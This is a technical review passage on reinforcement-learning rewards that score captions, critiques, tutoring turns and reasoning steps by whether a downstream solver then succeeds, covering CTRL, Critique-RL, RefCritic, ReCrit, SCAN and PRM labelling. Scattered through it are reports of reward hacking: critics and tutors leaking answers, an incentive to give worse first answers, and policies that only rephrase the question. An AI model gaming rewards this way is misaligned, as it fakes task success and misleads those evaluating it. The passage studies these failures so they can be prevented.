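*Clarification as Supervision* (Gkountouras and Titov, 2025) addresses missing information instead. Its captioner describes an image for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which then solves a maths problem about the image. During training, the reasoning model may ask for a missing detail, and a frozen copy of the original captioner replies. The reward is 1 for a correct answer without a clarification, 0.7 for a correct answer with one, and 0 for a wrong answer. A nearly sufficient caption therefore gets more credit than a useless one.

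With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the captioner, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 39.0% before training, 40.3% after training with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and 43.4% after training with the clarification reward. The reasoner could not ask for clarifications in these tests, so the captions themselves had become more useful. When the researchers allowed questions again to count them, the reasoner asked 29% fewer on one benchmark and 39% fewer on another if the captioner had been trained with the clarification reward rather than the ordinary one.

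The method has no separate check for false statements. The reasoner can ask about details the caption omits, but it has no reason to ask about an error stated confidently. If the error affects the solution, the reward is probably 0; otherwise, the caption can still earn 1. Unlike in CapRL, the captioner also sees the question in advance, so it could learn to put its own solution into the caption.

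The partial reward usually encourages the captioner to state details it is unsure of. Suppose the reasoner needs one length from a diagram and solves the problem whenever it has the correct length. A captioner that is right half the time earns an average reward of 0.5 by stating the length. If it leaves the length out, its average reward is 0.7 times the probability that the frozen copy supplies the correct one. Leaving it out is better only if the copy is right more than 71% of the time, and the copy started with the same ability to read images as the captioner.

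## Critique models rewarded by whether the revision is correct

Unlike a captioner, which describes an image from scratch, a critic comments on an existing answer. That answer may already be right, so the best critique is sometimes to recommend no changes.

Usually, the solver answers a question, the critic comments on the answer, and the solver revises it. The critique is the upstream output, and the revision is the downstream task. A program checks the revision, and the result is the critic's reward. The critic therefore gets no reward for a sound critique that the solver fails to carry out, and it gets full reward for an empty one if the first answer was already right or the solver finds its own mistake on a second look.

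### Critiques of computer programs

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic for programming problems with a method called CTRL. The solver, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, stayed fixed, and the critic started as a copy of it. Each critique analyses a program, suggests changes and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The solver then revises the program once. The critique receives a reward of 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compares several critiques of the same program.

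Few of an untrained critic's comments lead to a revision that passes the tests, so CTRL first trains the critic by imitation. The model writes critiques with access to the test results, then learns to produce the same critiques without them. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, as percentages of all problems.

| Critic | Final program passes | Wrong program repaired | Right program broken |
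|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

Almost two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from revisions breaking fewer correct programs. Five rounds of critique and revision raised the pass rate to 16.24%. One round with the same critic raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 20.61% to 23.03%, so the critic could also help a solver it had not been trained with. The original solver gained less on two easier collections, with increases of 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.0 on MBPP+.

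A single revision is a noisy test of a critique. Suppose a sound critique leads to a passing program 30% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time. Then 70% of sound critiques receive no reward, and the reward gap J is only 0.25. Sampling six revisions and rewarding the critique if any of them passes, the rule R3S uses for translations, would raise J to 0.62.

CTRL doesn't filter problems by pass rate, although Xie and colleagues note that problems that are too easy or too hard don't affect training with GRPO. As with translations, problems whose solutions the solver occasionally fixes by luck still affect it.

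The critic's verdicts improved mostly before reinforcement learning began. Their F1 score, averaged over passing and failing programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during imitation training, when the training data contained the true verdicts. Rewarding the critic for correct revisions then raised the score by only 0.5.

### Why a correct revision is a poor teacher of judgement

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of this weakness in a preliminary experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They trained a Qwen2.5-3B solver to follow critiques faithfully and froze it, then trained critics with three different rewards, all computed from the solver's two answers.

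| First answer and revision | Correctness of revision | Change in correctness | Larger reward for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first two rewards made critics too cautious. They encouraged the solver to leave its answers alone, so it changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones but fixed hardly any more wrong ones. The third reward made critics too aggressive. The solver fixed more wrong answers, but the critics did little to stop it from changing correct answers to wrong ones.

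Unsurprisingly, the first two rewards had the same effect. For any given first answer, they differ by a constant, which is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The critic can't influence the first answer, so subtracting that answer's score doesn't change which critiques score higher, and the critic's training updates are the same on average under both rewards.

A small calculation shows how the rewards can produce caution and aggression. Suppose 66% of first answers are right, which was this solver's accuracy on the GSM8K test. Suppose also that advice to change an answer repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 40% of right ones. A critic that can't tell right from wrong has two simple policies:

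| Policy | Average reward for a correct revision | Average reward with extra weight on repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every answer | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Challenge every answer | 0.46 | 0.15 |

The first reward favours approving every answer, while the third favours challenging every answer, even though doing so lowers the solver's accuracy from 66% to 46%. More generally, with these numbers, a critic maximises its expected reward by challenging answers whose chance of being right is below 33% under the first reward and below 71% under the third.

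A critic that judged every answer correctly would do only slightly better under any of the rewards. With the first reward, it would average 0.73, compared with 0.66 for a critic that approved every answer, because the solver fixes few of the wrong answers the critic identifies. Rewarding the verdict would give the perfect critic 1 and the approving critic 0.66, a gap five times as large. Training on revisions therefore pushes the critic strongly toward one verdict but only weakly toward telling correct answers from wrong ones.

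The measurements fit this account. With each reward, the critics became better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. Xi and colleagues suggest this happens because the rewards target helpful feedback but not judgement.

Critique-RL uses RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others but, unlike the related method GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. Under GRPO, the third reward would probably lose its extra weight on repairs. As with TRIT's 0.1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation would make 0.2 count as much as 1 among critiques of the same first answer.

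### Rewarding the verdict before the revision

Critique-RL trains the critic's judgement directly, much as TAPO adds a direct reward for translation quality. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the first answer is correct and 0 if not, regardless of the revision. In the second, it receives a reward for a correct revision plus a weighted reward for a correct verdict. A KL penalty keeps the critic close to the first-stage model so that it doesn't lose what it learned.

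The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's final answers. The middle column shows results with a critic that Xi and colleagues trained using the CTRL method, which bases the reward only on the revision. The training data did not include SVAMP or TheoremQA.

| Test | No critic | CTRL critic | Critique-RL critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% |
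| AQuA | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% |
| SVAMP | 80.3% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| TheoremQA | 19.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |

Critique-RL's average gain over having no critic was 9.02 percentage points on the three familiar tests and 5.70 on the two unfamiliar ones. The CTRL critic's gains were 5.1 and 3.3, so the better reward accounts for at most the remaining 3.9 and 2.5. Some of that difference could come from longer training, since Critique-RL has two stages of up to 500 steps each.

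Verdicts improved more clearly. On MATH, the Critique-RL critic correctly judged 85.2% of first answers, compared with 71.4% for the CTRL critic. Better judgement also seems to have improved the advice. When the researchers told each system which first answers were wrong, so the critics no longer had to judge, Critique-RL still did better.

The separate first stage matters less than having a verdict reward at all, though the differences are small. With the 3-billion-parameter model, dropping the first stage lowered accuracy on MATH from 48.6% to 47.6%. Keeping that stage but removing the verdict reward and the KL penalty from the second stage lowered it to 47.3%. Replacing the revision reward with the change in correctness, which should make no difference on average, lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA. These drops give some idea of how much the results vary by chance.

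### Reading a revision against the first answer

Subtracting the first answer's score from the reward doesn't help a critic whose solver is fixed, but that score matters for interpreting results. When a revision is correct, the first answer may have been correct too, and average accuracy can stay the same even when revisions fix many answers, if they spoil equally many.

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that receives criticism instead of the critic. The model answers a science question, reads a comment that opposes its answer, supports it or asks the model to check it, and then answers again. The comments come from templates and contain no scientific help, so a change of answer should come from the model's own re-examination.

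ReCrit gives each of the four possible outcomes its own reward. The last two columns show the advantages GRPO would compute for a group containing one of each outcome.

| First answer and second answer | ReCrit reward | Advantage from final answer only | Advantage from ReCrit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1.0 | +1 | +1.15 |
| Right, then right | 0.6 | +1 | +0.63 |
| Wrong, then wrong | −0.1 | −1 | −0.30 |
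| Right, then wrong | −1.0 | −1 | −1.48 |

A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether the model gives up a correct answer or never finds one. With that reward, a 9-billion-parameter model repaired 3.89% of answers and spoiled 3.72%, for a net gain of 0.17 percentage points. With a reward that distinguished the four possible outcomes (right or wrong before revision, and right or wrong after), it repaired 7.54% and spoiled 3.33%, for a net gain of 4.21 points. Most of the improvement came from more repairs. Tuning the weights then reduced the share of spoiled answers to 2.17%.

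The penalty for staying wrong has to be small. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased repairs, but at 0.4 repairs fell sharply and the model changed more right answers to wrong ones. The aggressive critics in the Critique-RL experiment behaved similarly. Too large a penalty for staying wrong encourages the model to change its answer even without a good reason.

Rewarding improvement can also encourage a model to give worse first answers. In ReCrit, fixing a mistake earns 1.0 and being right throughout earns 0.6, so a model could earn more by getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. Xu and colleagues apply the update mainly to the second answer, which limits this incentive. On a chemistry test, the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model's first answers fell from 53.5% to 50.5%, while its accuracy after criticism rose from 53.0% to 61.0%. The drop is small enough to be due to chance,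 and the larger model's first answers got no worse on any of the three tests.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards critiques by comparing the revised responses with the initial one, but a solver may improve its response simply because it gets another try, whatever the critique says. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured this effect on writing tasks. Revisions scored 2.78 points above the first drafts with the right critique, 0.55 above with a critique of some other text, and 0.97 above with no critique, so about a third of the apparent benefit didn't require a critique.

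Much of the improvement in one of the Critique-RL results may also have come from the second attempt alone. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was the solver on TheoremQA, revising with the CTRL critic raised accuracy from 21.6% to 29.0%. But only 21.3% of this critic's verdicts were correct, about what it would have scored by approving every answer.

GRPO removes the average effect of a second attempt, because all the critiques in a group concern the same first answer. But a useless critique can still be rewarded when the second attempt succeeds by luck. Kim and colleagues use a judge model to score each critique on whether it identifies a real weakness, whether the revision follows it, and whether that aspect of the text improves. A critic trained on this score led to a gain of 2.78 points, compared with 2.11 for one trained only on whether the revision was better. The same judge model produced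 both rewards, so the difference in gains comes from what it assessed.

Their work also shows how much the value of a critique depends on the solver. The judge rated critiques from larger critics more highly, but on average these helped the same solver little more than critiques from smaller critics did. Larger solvers improved substantially more than smaller ones when given identical critiques.

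### RefCritic's paired rewards

A critic can also judge well and still give poor advice. In *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), supervised training raised a 14-billion-parameter critic's accuracy at judging answers to AIME 2025 problems from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the solver's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The feedback often located an error without explaining how to fix it. The 80.6% may also be less impressive than it looks, because the solver was right only 14.4% of the time. If the tested answers were right equally often, a critic that called every answer wrong would have scored 85.6%.

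RefCritic's reinforcement learning therefore combines two rewards:

R = R_judge + λ · R_revise

R_judge is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R_revise is the share of eight revisions that are correct, but it counts only if the first answer was wrong and the critic identified it as wrong. If the first answer was correct, the critic earns nothing extra for correct revisions, whether or not it judged that answer correctly.

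This makes the reward less lopsided than the rewards in the Critique-RL experiment. If revisions repair 20% of wrong answers, as in the earlier calculation, the critic earns the most reward on average by challenging answers that are less than 55% likely to be right. Using eight revisions also makes the reward less noisy than CTRL's, which uses only one.

The training data help balance the verdicts too. Tang and colleagues keep at most one correct and one incorrect answer per problem, so a critic that always gives the same verdict is right only about half the time. They also drop problems that the solver gets right in all eight attempts or in none, whereas a solvability filter for translation removes only the hardest problems. A problem the solver always gets right provides no mistakes to criticise, and revised answers to a problem it never solves would mostly be wrong however good the critique.

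Because revisions take a lot of compute to generate, training begins with 600 steps at λ = 0, which reward only verdicts, followed by 300 steps at λ = 1. An ablation with Qwen2.5-14B compared this schedule with rewarding only verdicts throughout. The scores are accuracy after one revision.

| Critic training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
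| Verdict reward throughout | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points, about a fifth of the total gain from reinforcement learning. The critic's verdicts matter so much partly because the solver revises only the answers the critic rejects. With a stronger solver, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the revision reward raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 1.2 points but slightly lowered the other two scores.

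### Answers in place of critiques

A critic can also earn the revision reward by solving the problem and telling the solver the answer. If the aim is useful criticism, this reward is a false positive, because it measures the critic's skill at mathematics.

*DeepCritic* (2025) tested several critics, one of which, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, often went on to give the correct answer even though it was instructed to stop at the first error. Revisions based on its critiques raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 74.0% to 80.0%, compared with 77.2% for the critic the paper proposes. The paper lists the 80.0% separately, under answer leakage.

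That critic had not been trained on whether revisions succeeded. A tutoring experiment shows how such training can affect the habit. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor with a reward based on how often a simulated student solved the problem after their conversation. They subtracted a penalty λ from the reward if judge models found that the tutor had given away the answer or been unhelpful.

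| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the rate of leakage. Some tutors broke the answer into fragments, asking questions such as "2+3=?". A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the leakage and kept 85% of the rise in the solve rate, so good results did not depend on giving answers away. Leakage was higher at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.75, so a larger penalty did not always reduce it.

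The penalty λ has to exceed what the tutor gains by telling the student the answer. If a student always succeeds after hearing the answer and succeeds 40% of the time after hints, the tutor's expected reward is 1 − λ for telling and 0.4 for hinting. Hinting is then the better choice only if λ is above 0.6, and this threshold is higher if the judges miss some leaks.

Other methods try to keep leaks out of the training data or away from the solver. RefCritic uses rules to remove critiques that might reveal the solution before supervised training, and its solver sees only the final suggestions, not the critic's long reasoning. The critic can still learn to put the answer in its suggestions during reinforcement learning, and the reward doesn't penalize this. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revision is correct and a separate rubric check finds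 the critique useful. *PEARL* (2026) uses a judge to score whole tutoring conversations, and avoiding leaks is one of the criteria.

Withholding the reference answer from the critic also helps prevent it from leaking the answer. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), a judge found leaks in at most 5% of the replies from any teacher model, and in fewer when the teacher had neither the answer nor a worked solution. But a critic that can solve the problem itself can still leak the answer.

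*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) detects leaks without using a judge. It trains a model to rewrite questions so that a solver answers them correctly. Another model measures how predictable the reference answer is from the original question and from the rewritten one, and the rewriter loses reward if predictability rises by more than a set factor. The same test could apply to critiques, but the limit would have to be set carefully, because pointing out a real error can also make the right answer easier to predict.

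## Reasoning steps scored by whether later attempts succeed

Researchers also use later success to judge the individual steps of a solution. A model continues from a step several times, and the number of continuations that reach the right answer determines the step's label. Researchers use these labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores every step of a solution instead of only its final answer. They can use the PRM's scores to select the best of several solutions or as rewards during reinforcement learning.

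Here, the step is the upstream output, finishing the solution is the downstream task, and the model that writes the continuations is the solver. Unsolvable problems do more harm here than in translation training, where GRPO ignores groups with equal rewards. A PRM learns from each label separately, so if the solver never solves a problem, its correct steps are all labeled as errors and the PRM trains on them.

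### Two labels from the same continuations

People labelled the steps for early PRMs, as in PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 labelled steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the people with a solver. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimated it from N continuations, of which k are correct:

hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, otherwise 0

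soft label = k / N

If three of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. TRIT and R3S use the hard-label rule for translations, with N = 6. R3S also tried a graded reward, which corresponds to the soft label.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions, using hard labels and N = 8. Rewards from the resulting PRM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%. Rewards from a model that scored only whole solutions raised it to 81.8%.

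They also labelled 160 steps by hand to check the method. With a 70-billion-parameter solver and N = 4 continuations per step, 86% of the hard labels were right. Accuracy fell with more continuations, and they attribute the fall to false positives. The standard error is nearly three points, so the fall could be due to chance, but we would expect a fall from the arithmetic anyway. Suppose a continuation succeeds 30% of the time after a correct step and 10% of the time after a wrong one. The last column gives the reward gap J, the difference between the two middle columns.

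| Continuations | Correct step labelled correct | Wrong step labelled correct | Reward gap J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 76% | 34% | 0.42 |
| 8 | 94% | 57% | 0.37 |
| 16 | 99.7% | 81% | 0.18 |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 97% | 0.03 |

Extra continuations first rescue correct steps and then mostly excuse wrong ones.

### One example of each error

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes the olympiad problem of finding all positive integers a, b and c such that a³ + b³ + c³ = (abc)². The answer is 1, 2 and 3 in any order, since 1 + 8 + 27 = 36 = 6². Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved it in one of eight attempts. The successful attempt starts by ruling out a = b = c, because 3a³ = a⁶ would require a³ = 3, which no integer satisfies.

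A reasoning step can be correct and still leave a hard problem to solve. If each of eight continuations from the step has a one-in-eight chance of success, all eight fail with probability (7/8)⁸, or 34%. The step then gets a label of 0, a false negative caused by the solver's weakness.

*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the opposite error. Two perfect squares differ by 133, and the task is to find their smallest possible sum. The partial solution correctly writes (x + y)(x − y) = 133, but then factors 133 as 13 × 10, which is 130. A weak solver continues with these factors and gets a fraction. A strong solver finds that they don't give whole numbers, switches to 19 × 7, and gets x = 13 and y = 6. The sum is 169 + 36 = 205, the right answer, so the false factorisation gets a label of 1.

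Repairs of this kind are common in long reasoning, where a model often rechecks its own work. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the First Error* that correct steps can follow an early mistake, and that methods mislabel these steps when they treat everything after the first error as wrong. They instead used a model judge to label 1.7 million samples.

### Sampled labels against human and model judgments

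In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team compared three sources of labels. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on sampled hard labels, on a 72-billion-parameter model's judgments of the same solutions, and on the human labels in PRM800K. They tested each PRM in two ways. On ProcessBench, the PRM had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none, and its F1 score combined accuracy on solutions with and without errors. In the other test, the PRM picked one of eight solutions to each problem and was scored only on whether that solution's final answer was correct.

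| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on sampled labels was the worst at finding errors, even though it had over three times as many training solutions as the human-label PRM. The deficit came from hard problems. On GSM8K, it scored 74.0, above the human-label PRM's 68.2, but on OlympiadBench it scored 19.4 against 50.7. It accepted only 41.3% of the flawless olympiad solutions, while the human-label PRM accepted 87.3%. These results would be expected if the solver often fails after correct steps on hard problems and the PRM learns to reject such steps.

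The order reverses when the PRM only has to pick a right answer, but the differences are at most a point, and simple majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than all three. Zhang and colleagues explain that sampled labels estimate the chance of future success, not whether the current step is correct. On ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the error 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for the human-label PRM.

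### Keeping only labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then discarded every solution for which the sampled labels and the model judge disagreed about the location of the first error, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

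Requiring agreement cut a larger collection from 3 million examples to 1.5 million. The final 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the judge model scored 61.2, so the sampled labels seem to have added information that the judge lacked. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar rule and discarded about 51% of its data.

Comparing labels from two solvers can also catch errors. On 50 problems from PRM800K, *Athena* found that hard labels from the weak Mistral-7B were right 78.2% of the time and those from the strong Qwen2.5-72B 83.4% of the time. Where the two agreed, 94.1% of the labels were right. If the solvers' mistakes were independent, they would agree on 69% of steps and be right on 95% of those. The measured 94.1% is close to this, so the two solvers seem to make largely different mistakes.

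The examples above suggest why. Suppose the strong solver succeeds wherever the weak one does. Then they agree that a step is correct only when the weak solver succeeds, and that it is wrong only when the strong solver fails. The labels that survive include few wrong steps marked correct, because the weak solver rarely repairs a wrong step, and few correct steps marked wrong, because the strong solver rarely fails after a correct one.

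Requiring the weak and strong solvers to agree discards the steps from which only the strong solver succeeds. These include wrong steps that the strong solver repaired, but also correct steps on problems too hard for the weak solver. The requirement therefore reduces coverage of hard problems, as a high solvability threshold does.

Athena reports that a PRM trained on about 5,000 agreed samples did very well compared with one trained on 300,000 ordinary samples, and that labeling took 1/45 of the compute. But training started from a reward model already trained on 600,000 whole solutions, so 5,000 samples might not be enough without that earlier training.

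### Filtering and adjusting by pass rate

SCAN applies a solvability filter to reasoning steps. Ding and colleagues first measured where labelling errors occur, using the 3,400 human-labelled solutions in ProcessBench. For each of four solvers, they estimated the pass rate on every question from 16 attempts, then used eight continuations to label each step. Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on questions with low pass rates, while correctly labelled solutions were mostly on questions with high pass rates.

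SCAN therefore labels steps only for questions where the solver's pass rate exceeds a threshold. The solver attempts the original question, much as in the R3S filter. A PRM trained on 101,000 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter solver scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as the 56.5 scored by a PRM trained on human labels.

This PRM has a weakness on hard problems that its average doesn't show. It accepted only 45.4% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions, about half the rate of the human-label PRM. It was better at finding errors, which kept its average up. It was trained on questions that a small solver can easily answer, so it may have seen few examples of correct but difficult reasoning. A difference in subject matter is an unlikely explanation, because both PRMs were trained on MATH problems.

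SCAN also adjusts some labels for question difficulty. For steps close to the first apparent error, it divides the share of successful continuations by the question's pass rate and caps the result at 1. If two of eight continuations succeed, the label is 1 on a question with a pass rate of 25% and 0.25 on one that the solver always gets right. Only the filter helps with a correct step from which every continuation fails, because the label is still 0 after the division.

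This adjustment may reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues tried requiring two or more successes out of eight before calling a step correct, and results on both of their tests got worse as the requirement rose. But Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, argue that steps with only a few successes out of 16 behave like incorrect steps mislabeled as correct. A low success rate is normal for a correct step on a hard problem but suggests an error on an easy one, so no fixed requirement suits both.

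GenPRM (Zhao et al.) compares the success rate after a step with the rate before it, and labels the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. A step that lowers the solver's chance of success from 90% to 30% therefore counts as wrong, although it would almost always get a hard label of 1. GenPRM samples up to 128 continuations per step on hard problems, but the ratio is still noisy. If the true success rate is 9% both before and after a harmless step, the measured ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

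Labels need to be varied as well as reliable. In the visual reasoning dataset that Li and colleagues studied, hard labels from 16 continuations marked only 3.57% of steps as wrong. When they trained PRMs on a quarter of the 565,000 solutions, favouring solutions with both right and wrong steps worked best, followed by choosing those with the lowest success rates, and then by choosing at random. A PRM trained on a tenth of the data, selected for a mix of labels and for high success rates on the steps labelled correct, matched one trained on the full set.

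That collection was large enough to contain a lot of repetition, and training on even a random quarter of it gave only moderately worse results than training on the whole. Much less data could be removed from a set as small as TRIT's without hurting results.

### What a stronger solver changes

A stronger solver fails less often after correct steps. Math-Shepherd found in a small test that larger solvers produced labels closer to the human ones, and in the Athena test, which was also small, the strong solver's labels were about five points more accurate.

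The benefit is limited because a stronger solver also repairs more mistakes. In the SCAN measurements, a Llama solver's labels that placed the first error too late were spread fairly evenly across questions. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, such labels were concentrated on questions that were easy for it, where it could recover from a bad step. A filter that keeps easy questions also keeps these wrong labels.

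The overall noise rates fit this account. After SCAN's corrections, the share of noisy samples fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for those labelled by Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 51.8% to 29.4% for those labelled by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the stronger solver, whose labels had been slightly cleaner at first. Repairs are a likely reason, though Qwen also solves more of the hard questions, where errors may be harder to locate.

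Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured repairs more directly. They used a judge model to find successful continuations that explicitly corrected the step being scored, and counted those as failures. The table compares hard labels with human labels before and after this change, using a 7-billion-parameter judge.

| Solver | F1 of ordinary labels | F1 after discounting repairs |
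|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.551 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.549 | 0.680 |

The smallest solver gave the best labels, but the table doesn't show that a larger size makes labels worse. Label quality differs mainly between models specialised in mathematics and general ones, and varies little with size within either group. Discounting repairs helped the general models most, which suggests that repairs caused more of their labelling errors.

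A process reward model (PRM) trained on ordinary labels scored 30.4 on ProcessBench. Training with labels that discount later repairs of mistakes raised the score to 44.3. In one solution, the ordinary PRM gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. With the new labels, the PRM gave that step 42.6.

Xie and colleagues then addressed correct steps from which the solver had failed to reach the right answer. They repeatedly replaced labels that differed sharply from the PRM's predictions, which raised the score to 57.4. Agreement with human labels improved in each round, although this method could reinforce a PRM's mistakes.

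*BayesianPRM*, the method in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), also corrects for inflated step scores. It combines several estimates of a step's reward and shifts weight towards the lower ones to allow for uncertainty about the solver.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) rewards a reasoning step by how much it changes a solver's chance of success. This reward can be useless when the solver is very strong. If the solver succeeds from any point, the change is close to zero for both good and bad steps. The same happens if the solver always fails.

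The experiments varied the solver's strength by letting a 2-billion-parameter model make K attempts and keeping the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability Q, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − Q)^K, the same formula as for a hard label with K continuations. When the resulting rewards guided a step-by-step search for solutions, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a 9-billion-parameter solver gave more useful rewards than the larger model itself. The aim was to reach more right answers, so these experiments don't show which solver best identifies incorrect steps.

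Setlur and colleagues also tried using a strong solver's chance of success directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. The trained models learned only to rephrase the question. A strong solver is still likely to succeed when given a rephrased question, so rephrasing earns a high reward without bringing the solution any closer.
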